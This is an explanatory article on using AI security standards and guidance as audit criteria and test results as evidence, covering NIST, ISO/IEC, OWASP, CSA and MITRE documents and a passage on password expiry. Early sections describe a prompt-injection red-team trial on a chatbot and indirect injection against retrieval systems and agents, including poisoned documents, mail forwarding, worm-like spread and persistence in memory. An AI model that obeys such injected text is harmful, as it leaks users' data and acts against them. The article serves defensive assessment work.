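# Standards and Guidance Documents as Evidence in AI Security Assessments

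## The documents and the systems they are applied to

An AI security assessment examines how someone could attack an AI system, what the attack would achieve, and whether the safeguards are good enough for the owner's intended use. Assessors usually draw on standards, in which a recognised body sets requirements or recommended practice, and on guidance documents, in which an official or expert body gives advice but sets no requirement that an auditor could certify.

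A handful of bodies issue most of these documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US federal agency for measurement and standards. ISO and IEC are international standards organisations that publish jointly on information technology. OWASP is an open community of software security practitioners, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a nonprofit that began with cloud computing, and MITRE is a nonprofit corporation that does research for the US government. None of their documents describes the particular system under review. Some concern the management of a company and others concern a setting that a tester can check in an afternoon, so they are not interchangeable, although it is easy to cite them as if they were.

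### What an assessment has to decide

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) divides an assessment into six phases. The assessor sets the scope, lists the assets, identifies the threats to them, looks for weaknesses, attacks the system to see which are real, and reports the results with repairs in order of priority.

The researchers' own trial of the method was small, but it illustrates the kind of decision the method produces. They tested a sandboxed chatbot running on Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model from Meta. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customers' emails into its prompt. The researchers ran 50 hostile prompts three times each and counted an attack as successful if the model left its task, disclosed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. The attacks succeeded in 80% of attempts. The researchers scored the risk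 as likelihood times impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and got 4 × 5 = 20, the lowest score in their "critical" band. They then stripped markup from the retrieved documents and enclosed each email in tags that marked it as a customer's text. The success rate fell to 15% and the score to 2 × 5 = 10, or "medium".

Someone must still decide whether "medium" is acceptable. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because the answer depends so heavily on the application. A score of 10 might be tolerable for a chatbot that can only talk about products but not for one that can change customers' accounts. The figures also call for some caution because they come from one small model. Some of the published rates have presumably been rounded, since 85%, for instance, does not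 match a whole number of successes in the 30 runs for each category of attack. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

Organisations at different points in the supply chain commission assessments, since one company may train the model, another host it and a third build the application. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) distinguishes five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider (which runs the platform that connects models to business software), application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. Its accompanying questionnaire is for both organisations assessing themselves and buyers evaluating a vendor. An application provider usually wants to know what to fix before release. A customer has to decide whether to connect the product to its own mail, files or accounts, and often has less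 information because it can send prompts to a hosted model but cannot inspect the weights or training data.

### How retrieval systems and agents work

A retrieval system, which uses a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is an application that fetches documents and puts them in a language model's prompt. Before any user asks a question, indexing software splits the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors alongside the text. When a user asks a question, the system converts it into a vector the same way and searches for the closest passages, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The application then inserts the closest few passages into the prompt, together with the question and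 the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the model writes its answer from the combined text.

Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the process with a financial assistant. A user asks for ACME's net income in the first quarter of 2020, the system fetches the company's results announcement, and the model answers $2.5 billion. This matters for security because the announcement reaches the model as text in the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

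An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools, often with memory. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a code interpreter. The model writes a plan and names a tool to call and its inputs. The software executes the call and adds the result to the next prompt. The model then chooses its next step based on the result, and the loop continues until the model stops calling tools. If the agent has memory, the software also saves notes from one task and loads them into the prompts for later ones. Many agents have a tool for searching a document store, so the same product can be both a retrieval system and an agent.

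Both are open to prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions in language models. They compare it to SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that an attacker has typed into a form field. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models offer no separation with the same guarantee.

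An indirect attacker needs no account on the system, only control over something the system will read. The victim is often the legitimate user. To attack a retrieval system, the attacker has to get a document into the index and word it so that the search returns it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called Phantom, in which a single poisoned document in the knowledge base was enough to serve several hostile purposes. The model may then give a false summary, suppress a source, or leak private data by sending it to a web address the attacker controls.

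With an agent, the same text can lead to actions. An assistant inside an email program could forward private messages to the attacker, or send the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list, spreading it like a computer worm. If the agent saves an instruction from the text to its memory, the instruction can reappear in a later task, after the original email or page is gone.

To defend against prompt injection, developers have trained models to rank instructions by their source, marked untrusted passages in the prompt and added detectors. Vassilev and colleagues judged in March 2025 that none of these measures gave full protection, and suggested that designers assume injection is possible whenever a model processes untrusted input. Designers could, for example, split the work between models with different permissions. Official advice was still cautious in October 2026, when three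 NIST specialists and a colleague from MITRE published ten design tenets for agent identity. These include the view that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An assessor therefore has to examine both how often injection succeeds and what an attacker can reach when it does.

### The documents by kind

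ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation governs its AI (policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, review). An outside auditor can certify an organisation that meets them, and the certificate covers the management system within a stated scope. A newer scheme, AIUC-1, focuses on the product. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes it as a certification of the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that leaves general IT security to companion standards.

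Control catalogues are more concrete. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard, and NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for all kinds of information systems. To adapt it to AI, NIST is preparing overlays, which select and adjust controls for a given type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, for assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The project page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" to comply with an executive order of 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order requires federal agencies to use the new term, that the term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and that older documents keep their wording. Progress on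 the overlays is slow, and on 20 October 2026 the page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft overlay for language models or agents.

CSA wrote its AI Controls Matrix for AI from the start, building on its older cloud catalogue. Version 1.1, released by late June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. One domain, with 13 controls, covers the model itself, including prompt injection and the protection of model weights. The matrix comes with guidelines for auditors and a 320-item questionnaire. It also shows that the kinds of document overlap, since under CSA's STAR for AI programme a company can submit its answers to a public registry as a self-assessment and then seek certification through a third-party audit.

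A control objective can leave open what would count as meeting it. The OWASP AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is more specific, with requirements that a tester can check one at a time. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on vector databases and memory, on agents, and on the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. One requirement in the chapter on agents is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 suits systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, written for the assurance firm LRQA, recommends the standard to chief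 information security officers as a practical way to verify how their organisations build and run AI. LRQA has a commercial interest in such work, but the description is accurate.

Ranked risk lists have the more modest purpose of raising awareness, and OWASP classifies its two Top 10s, one for applications built on language models and one for agentic applications, under that heading. Each entry describes a risk, with attack scenarios and possible mitigations, but gives no criterion for whether a system passes or fails. OWASP (2026) released the current list for language models on 3 August 2026, with new rankings that draw on thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, the risk that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs, now ranks third. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity called it the risk on which expert opinion and the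 incident record agree most clearly (OWASP, 2026).

Attack taxonomies describe what attackers do. NIST AI 100-2e2025 (Vassilev et al.) classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each class of attack has an identifier (indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015), so two assessors can be sure they mean the same thing. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques, mitigations and case studies, is larger and changes faster. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A new filter separates emerging threats from mature ones. Because it includes case studies, ATLAS is closer to a body of evidence than a list of requirements could be, but that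 evidence is about other people's systems.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and more general than any catalogue. It organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI, adds risks particular to that technology and proposes actions. Neither document specifies which settings an assessor should check. Both remain available while NIST revises the framework.

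The remaining documents only give advice. Of these, ISO/IEC 27090 is the most likely to mislead, because it is an International Standard and a reader might expect it to set requirements as ISO/IEC 42001 does. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026. According to its official scope, it provides information to help organisations understand the consequences of security threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle, and describes how to detect and mitigate those threats. It applies to organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI. Because it offers information and descriptions rather than requirements, an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it. The final draft, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite it, had the word "guidance" in its title, but the published version does not.

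The differences in kind also explain some surprising numbers in crosswalks, the tables that match entries in one document to entries in another. Bregkou's crosswalk finds a full counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for 145 of the 247 objectives in CSA's matrix, and none for only 5. In the two NIST risk documents, it finds a full counterpart for 18 and none for 110. These gaps need not be flaws in NIST's work. Bregkou explains that the NIST documents are risk frameworks, which leave infrastructure security to other documents such as SP 800-53. That is a fair account of them, though it comes from CSA, whose own matrix covers what they leave out.

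| Document | Issuer | Kind | Certificate available? | Version and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC | Certifiable requirements | Yes, for an organisation's management system | 2023 edition |
| SP 800-53 | NIST | Control catalogue | No | Revision 5 (2020, with later updates); AI overlays in preparation |
| AI Controls Matrix | CSA | Control catalogue | Yes, through STAR for AI Level 2 | Version 1.1, out by late June 2026 |
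| AISVS | OWASP | Testable requirements | No; a tester can verify a system against it | Version 1.0; 1.01 in development |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Ranked risk list | No | 2026 edition, August 2026 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Ranked risk list | No | First edition, December 2025 |
| AI 100-2e2025 | NIST | Attack taxonomy | No | Final, March 2025 |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Attack taxonomy | No | Monthly releases; version 5.4.0 came out in February 2026 |
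| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Voluntary framework | No | Version 1.0, January 2023; under revision |
| AI 600-1 | NIST | Voluntary framework (generative AI profile) | No | Final, July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC | Advice | No | First edition, October 2026 |

Version numbers matter more here than in most fields. OWASP warns that the identifiers of AISVS requirements may change between versions, and asks writers to prefix each identifier with the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. ATLAS changes even faster. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 in version 5.1.0 a month later, so an assessor's claim to have tested every ATLAS technique means little without the release number.

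## Why a standard is a criterion and a test result is evidence

Most of the documents in the table above set out how a system or organisation ought to be. An assessor still has to find out how the one under review actually is, and auditors have standard terms for this comparison. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) defines audit criteria as a "set of requirements used as a reference against which objective evidence is compared". Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. An audit finding is the result of evaluating the evidence against the criteria, and it indicates either conformity, which means that a requirement is fulfilled, or nonconformity.

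ISO lists industry standards as criteria, along with laws, contracts and a company's own procedures. It treats testing as one way to obtain objective evidence, as are observation and measurement. ISO wrote these definitions for audits of management systems but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence, so they can also be used in a security assessment.

Suppose an assessor is checking a company's purchasing agent against the OWASP requirement quoted earlier, that an agent's identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule. The company's policy prescribes a new credential every month, and its log for the past six months shows six credentials, one issued at the start of each month. The requirement is the criterion, the log is the evidence, and conformity is the finding. A three-month gap in the log would change the finding to nonconformity but leave the criterion unchanged.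 Without the log, the assessor could cite the requirement but could not reach a finding.

Evidence can also lack a criterion. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured a 15% attack success rate after repairing their chatbot, but that rate becomes a finding only once someone has set a limit to compare it with.

A document can be a criterion for one question and evidence for another. The OWASP text is excellent evidence of what practitioners recommended in 2026, but it is not evidence about the purchasing agent. Even a finding of conformity doesn't establish effectiveness, which ISO defines separately as the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the intended results. For example, the agent's credentials could rotate every month and still be stolen if an attacker copies each new one from the same unprotected file.

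*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) draws the same line for agents between evaluation, which concerns what happened, and governance, which concerns what should happen. The two independent researchers compared 24 sources, nine of them official frameworks or standards. They rated the ISO and NIST documents low both on outcomes and on control of an agent while it runs, though they call these ratings illustrative. Their account of the steps between a rule and its result is more useful. If a rule requires a manager to approve any order above €5,000, software has to hold the order until the manager approves it, which they call orchestration, and a record has to show afterwards that the approval came first, which they call assurance. An auditor will look in that record for evidence that the rule worked.

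### Four claims behind one citation

Consider a sentence that could appear in almost any assessment: "The assistant's handling of untrusted email is in line with OWASP guidance on prompt injection." A reader may take it as support for any of four claims:

- good practice requires a certain safeguard
- experts regard prompt injection as a serious risk
- this assistant conforms
- this assistant resists attack

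The document alone can support the claim about good practice, provided that the assessor reads its wording closely. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), whose volume on authentication covers passwords, is unusually explicit about which of its statements are requirements. SHALL, in capitals, marks a strict requirement, while SHOULD marks a course that NIST prefers but does not require. NIST also labels each section as normative (mandatory for compliance) or informative. The section on security considerations is informative, so an assessor who cites it can write that NIST advises a measure, but not that NIST requires it. Even a SHALL shows only what NIST requires, and anyone who concludes that good practice requires it too is relying on NIST's judgement.

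The document is also rough evidence of expert opinion. A risk's inclusion on a list shows that the compilers thought it belonged there, but not how many of them disagreed or how often the attack happens. OWASP used incident data for its 2026 ranking, so that order isn't based on opinion alone. The seriousness of a risk also depends on the system. Excessive agency ranks third on OWASP's list for language models, but it matters little for a chatbot that has no tools and can take almost no actions.

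A claim that the assistant conforms to a standard needs evidence about the assistant. In this example, the claim also needs a better criterion, because an assistant can hardly conform to a ranked list that sets no requirements it could fail to meet.

Readers usually care most about the claim that the assistant resists attack, which the document supports least. Supporting it requires attacking the assistant, or at least showing that similar systems that conformed were hard to attack. An assessor can keep the claims apart by stating each one separately, for example that OWASP recommends marking untrusted content, that the tester confirmed on a given date that the assistant marks every incoming email, and that 12 of 200 hostile emails still made the assistant forward a message. A reader can then accept the first two statements and still worry about the third.

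### How far conformity should move belief

Conformity can still be some evidence of resistance. Its strength depends on how much more often resistant systems conform than vulnerable ones do, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the effect on belief:

odds after the observation = odds before × (share of resistant systems that show it ÷ share of vulnerable systems that show it)

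Suppose an assessor thinks a system has a 50% chance of being resistant, meaning that it would withstand a specified attacker for a specified time. Suppose also that 90% of resistant systems and 80% of vulnerable ones conform to some standard. These figures are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from studies of compliant organisations. Out of 200 systems, half of them resistant, 90 resistant and 80 vulnerable ones would conform. Learning that the system conforms therefore raises the assessor's estimate from 50% to 90/170, or about 53%. Now suppose that 95% of resistant systems and 20% of vulnerable ones pass an attack test. Out of the same 200 systems, 95 resistant and 20 vulnerable ones would pass, so a pass raises the estimate from 50% to 95/115, or about 83%.

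| Observation | Share of resistant systems | Share of vulnerable systems | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Does not conform | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Passes the attack test | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Fails the attack test | 5% | 80% | 0.0625 | 6% |

If 90% of resistant systems conform to a checklist and 80% of vulnerable systems do too, conformity is only weak evidence of resistance. It would be stronger evidence if fewer vulnerable systems conformed. Nonconformity is more informative here, because 20% of vulnerable systems fail to conform compared with 10% of resistant ones. The audit is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a system than for settling them.

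A test can also be weak evidence. If the testers use only old, widely published prompts, developers may have trained their models against them, and perhaps 60% of vulnerable systems pass. The ratio then drops to about 1.6, and a pass raises belief only to 61%. The result also depends on the starting belief. Vassilev and colleagues judged that no available defence fully protected against prompt injection, so an assessor might reasonably start at 10% for an agent that reads email from strangers. Conformity then raises belief only to 11%, and a pass on the better test raises it to about 35%, so the agent is still more likely vulnerable than not.

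An assessor who has both results can multiply the two ratios, which gives a probability of 84% when starting from even odds. This is valid only if systems that conform are no more likely than others to pass the test, both among resistant systems and among vulnerable ones. If the standard itself requires the same attack test, the assessor would count one observation twice.

### Claims of necessity

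The example defines resistance in terms of a specified attacker and a specified time. Without those limits, nobody could identify a resistant system by observation, because a successful attack might still come later. Herley (2016) bases an argument about security advice on this fact in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

Here, a secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security, whatever the measure is, because that would require identifying a secure system that lacks it. For example, Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not count against the claim that such passwords are insecure.

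One successful attack on a system that has X, by contrast, refutes the claim that X is sufficient. Each new attack can therefore add a measure to the list of things defenders must do, but no observation can remove one. As an example of where this can lead, Herley considers using a separate password for every account, which is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to the others. If it were also necessary, someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi.

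One possible solution is to define security as meeting a fixed set of goals, which is roughly what a standard offers. An assessor can then test whether a system meets them. But the link between meeting the goals and avoiding harm is only partly testable. Although a successful attack on a conforming system would show that the goals were not enough, nothing could show that one of them was unnecessary.

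The weaker claim that X improves security is also hard to disprove. If people with and without the measure are harmed equally often, its defenders can explain the result in three ways. The measure may be a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Attackers may for now prefer an easier route. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to show anything. If it affects one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years. Each explanation can be true, but if someone always accepts one of them, no evidence can count against the claim. Herley suggests stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. Herley also argues that calling the measure a best practice does not help, because it amounts to making no claim at all.

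AI security documents contain many statements open to this objection. For example, no observation could refute "An agent is not secure without human approval for high-impact actions." A version that could turn out false would be "When hostile emails tell assistants to forward mail, assistants that need approval for outgoing messages forward less of it than assistants that do not." A tester could check this in an afternoon. The chatbot trial by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a claim of this kind, since the repairs might have made no difference. Two of the three replies do not apply to a laboratory attack, because the tester can stage it as often as necessary. The reply about adaptive attackers still applies, since real attackers may try something that the tester did not.

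Unrefutable claims also come without an order of priority. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about how important various pieces of user advice were. An organisation facing the long list of requirements in OWASP's AISVS has a similar problem. The standard's levels help it choose, but they do not reflect how much harm each requirement has prevented. The measures may still be useful, but Herley's complaint is that nobody receives feedback on whether they work.

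### The case of password expiry

The advice to change passwords every few months is a good test of the argument because NIST has both recommended it and advised against it. According to ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, NIST's earlier guidelines recommended regular resets. NIST's 2006 authentication guideline set out assumptions that would make some password rules necessary, but Herley points out that no observation could have refuted those assumptions and that NIST made clear they had no empirical support.

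Three years later, NIST still justified password advice in much the same way. It released a draft of *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2009) for public comment. In NIST's announcement, Scarfone said that password management as the guide described it would reduce the likelihood and impact of compromises, but the claim came without stated conditions. NIST had retired the draft by April 2016.

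The usual argument for password expiry is that a thief who has stolen a password loses access when the owner changes it. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption and found that, after mandatory changes, many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, count the experiment among recent severe tests of a security belief.

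In 2017 NIST changed its advice to say that services SHOULD NOT require periodic password changes but SHALL force a change if there is evidence of compromise. NIST explained in its FAQ that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and that they often alter the old one in a predictable way, such as by increasing a number. Summarizing the research, Paul Grassi of NIST said that composition rules and expiration "did little for security, while absolutely harming user experience" (quoted in Strom, 2017). In July 2025 NIST changed SHOULD NOT to SHALL NOT.

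This case is consistent with Herley's argument. Nobody identified an account that was certain to stay safe although its owner never changed the password, and nobody could have. Zhang and colleagues tested a reason for the advice in the form Herley recommends, with a stated condition (the attacker knows the old password) and a predicted result (the new one keeps the attacker out). The case does count against Herley's remark in the same paper that for defensive measures "there is no mechanism whatever for rejecting them". NIST rejected one a year later, after considering the reasons for it and the burden on users, although it took another eight years to move from "should not" to "shall not".

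The reversal also shows how much a finding depends on its criterion. A service could have forced a password change every 90 days since 2015. NIST discouraged this setting from 2017 but did not prohibit it until July 2025, and it is now a nonconformity for any service that claims to follow the current text. The setting stayed the same throughout, and publishing the new text did not make the service easier or harder to break into.

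NIST's reasons for reversing its advice on regular password changes apply to people who invent and remember passwords. They do not extend to OWASP's requirement to change agent credentials regularly, because software can generate a random key unrelated to the last one. Rotating such keys may well help by shortening the time for which a stolen key works. A tester can check that prediction, so it is a better argument for rotation than OWASP's authority.

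### What consensus can add

Defenders of standards can reasonably reply that a test samples one configuration and one team's attacks, often over a few days. The people who draft a standard may have run systems for years and seen failures too rare for a test to produce or too embarrassing for a company to publish. Herley's lifeboat example can also support their case. No survey of passengers on a ship that has never sunk would justify carrying lifeboats, and the best guide is the judgement of people who know about other ships.

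The consensus process can also be thorough. NIST (2025) spent almost four years on the current revision of its identity guidelines, with foundational research, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes digital ID guidelines, eliminates changing of passwords* reports that the 2017 reversal on password changes followed more than a year of public consultation. A consensus process can therefore incorporate contrary evidence when someone supplies it.

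Herley and van Oorschot quote a similar defence by Carl Landwehr, that engineers often invent useful rules of thumb before the underlying science exists, although the rules may not always work. They answer that such a rule has no authority apart from the evidence for it, and that people must keep re-examining it as computer systems change. Their position seems too strict for someone who has to configure an agent this week, since experienced opinion is better than nothing when there are no measurements.

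The number of comments on a document is a poor measure of how much experience it draws on. If thousands of commenters learned the same rule from the same textbook, their agreement adds very little. Password expiry was conventional advice for years, and the newer advice against it is more credible chiefly because NIST could point to research on what users do. There is also less experience to draw on with AI agents. OWASP's first ranked list for them is only a year old, whereas there are decades of experience with how people misuse passwords. Consensus is probably most useful for deciding what to test and for setting an assessor's initial beliefs. Once the system itself has been tested, the results should usually count for more than the consensus.

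### Grading standards and experiments on one scale

Researchers who review a field often rank their sources by strength, and they may put standards on the same scale as experiments. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of attacks on agents written with Sajad Homayoun, is an example. The two researchers started from about 100 candidates, took about 40 to a full reading, and graded the sources they kept from A to D:

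- **A:** peer-reviewed work with artefacts, such as code that others can run, or with formal proofs
- **B:** peer-reviewed work without artefacts
- **C:** preprints and other non-archival work by credible authors
- **D:** industry reports and grey literature, meaning material published outside academic channels

They also recorded whether each source included a live exploit or measurements. Their collection includes documents from OWASP, NIST and MITRE. The scheme has no separate grade for standards, so only grade D fits them.

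This ranking is sensible for evidence that attacks and defences work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun report that the evidence for attacks through tools and retrieval is mostly graded A or B, while the work on defences against multi-agent and lifecycle threats is mostly graded C. A security team can use these grades to decide which published defences to test most carefully before relying on them. The low grade for official documents is also a useful warning against treating an institution's name as proof that a safeguard works.

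The scale works badly for criteria. It puts an International Standard, which national standards bodies helped to draft, in the same class as a vendor's white paper. An assessor choosing a criterion needs to know who agreed to it, whether its wording is mandatory, whether the version is current and whether it fits the system under review, and peer review does not establish any of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves use OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS mainly as a vocabulary. They match their own classes of attack to the identifiers in both documents and cite research papers as evidence.

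The scale also does not cover evidence about the system under review, which an assessment needs most. A grade A paper can show that attackers took over another company's agent. A log from the agent under review is not peer reviewed, but it meets ISO's definition of audit evidence if it is relevant and verifiable. The assessor should ask how directly such evidence concerns the system and whether someone else could reproduce the result.

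NIST's password rules would get a D on this scale, below the peer-reviewed experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Yet an auditor can find a company in nonconformity with NIST's rules but not with the experiment, which sets no requirements.

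## How the documents are written and what data they rest on

How much an assessor should trust an expert consensus depends partly on what evidence the experts had and who could make them change the text. ISO and IEC decide by a vote of national bodies. NIST publishes drafts and responds to comments. OWASP holds a vote among practitioners, and in 2026 it combined the vote with incident data for the first time. Some of these procedures take longer than others, so two documents published in the same year can reflect attacks from quite different years.

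### National ballots at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC write standards in committees whose members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom. ISO/IEC 27090, the new standard on security threats to AI systems, came from SC 27, their joint subcommittee on information security. A project there normally goes through six steps:

1. A member proposes a new standard, and the committee votes on whether to start work.
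2. Experts from the national bodies write working drafts.
3. The committee sends a draft to its members for comment and revises it until it reaches consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points.
4. The national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on a draft International Standard, and can still ask for technical changes.
5. They have eight weeks to vote on a final draft. Editors may still correct the wording, but the committee holds technical objections over until the next revision.
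6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

Both the draft and the final draft need the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. With 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft has 70% support but fails, because 30% of the votes are against it. A fairly small minority of countries can therefore block a text, which gives drafters a reason to leave out anything contentious. A national body that votes against a draft has to give technical reasons, but the committee does not have to test whether the draft's advice works.

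According to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, SC 27 began the project in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. ISO27001security wrote the post at the final-draft stage and said that ISO standards usually take three years or more. ISO and IEC published this one in October 2026, after about four years. ISO27001security also complains that the text deals largely with deliberate attacks and gives too little space to bugs, design flaws and insiders, but concedes that standardising anything in a field that changes daily is extremely difficult.

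The final draft is closed to technical changes, so the content is older than the date on the cover suggests. An assessor who uses the standard for a subject that changes quickly should find out when the technical text closed and use other sources for attacks that have appeared since.

### Public drafts at NIST

NIST staff, often with outside specialists, write a draft and publish it for comment, commonly for a month or two. For a new kind of document, they may publish a concept paper or an outline first. Anyone can comment, but there is no vote, and the staff decide how to respond before issuing another draft or the final text. One researcher with a good experiment can therefore, at least in principle, change a document that many companies like. For example, NIST eventually changed its advice on password expiry because of research on how people choose passwords. In practice, companies with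 compliance departments probably have more time to write comments than researchers do.

NIST's procedure is not reliably faster than ISO's, as the identity guidelines and the unfinished AI control overlays show. Some drafts, like the 2009 guide to password management, never become final, so assessors should say when a NIST document they cite is a draft.

### OWASP's vote and its incident data

OWASP works less formally. Hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks matter most, and before 2026 their votes alone determined the order of the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that the 2026 edition was the first for which the project had enough incident data to use in the ranking.

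The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to assign the records to risks. The classifiers found enough detail to do this in 6,639 records and left out the other 1,075, about 14%. In the final ranking, the vote carried 75% of the weight and the incident data 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads chose this split because they regard the list as a "consensus product" and did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. They still wanted the data to be able to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence differed widely.

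In OWASP's announcement, Wilson described this as testing the community's expertise against real incidents, but "adjusting" would be a better word, since the vote still outweighs the data by three to one. The data also have limits. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw in one product, whether or not anyone has exploited it, while an entry in a harm database describes something that happened to somebody. Adding the two together counts an unexploited flaw the same as an actual loss, and a flaw in a product with ten users the same as a flaw in one with ten million.

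The incidents also come without a count of the applications in use, so they cannot give a rate. By contrast, OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications draws on contributed data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools. With a total like that, one can estimate what share of applications had a given flaw.

The changes in rank are easy to compute from the two lists:

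| Risk (2026 name) | Rank in 2025 edition | Rank in 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
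| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

Published accounts disagree about which entries moved most, so the changes are worth calculating from the rankings. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls the rise of Excessive Agency the biggest climb, but its own list shows Excessive Agency rising three places and Unbounded Consumption (attacks or faults that run up excessive computing costs) rising four. The largest move in either direction is the fall of Improper Output Handling, which concerns software that passes on a model's output without checking it.

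These changes do not show how much the new data affected the ranking. Help Net Security attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to practitioners' growing worry about cost, so the biggest climb on the list seems to result more from the vote than from the incidents. OWASP also redrew some of the categories. Improper Output Handling fell to last place even though its entry now covers more. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, and that output handling had not become safe. Isolating the effect of the data would require comparing the final 2026 ranking with the ranking by that year's votes alone.

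The reshuffle also makes citations by number ambiguous unless they give the edition. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption now. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a blog post from Taiwan, records that on 5 and 12 August the project's landing page still presented the 2025 list as the latest, although the new one was already available on another page of the site. Eric also found that page dated 3 August and the document's cover dated 4 August, which probably explains why press reports give different release dates.

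### What a quarter of the weight can do

The choice of 25% can matter a great deal for a single entry. Suppose a project ranks risks once by votes and once by incidents, and then takes a weighted average of the two ranks. In this invented example, risk A comes 1st in the vote and 12th in the data, while risk B comes 4th in the vote and 2nd in the data. If the data have weight *w*, the scores are:

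- A: 1 × (1 − *w*) + 12 × *w* = 1 + 11*w*
- B: 4 × (1 − *w*) + 2 × *w* = 4 − 2*w*

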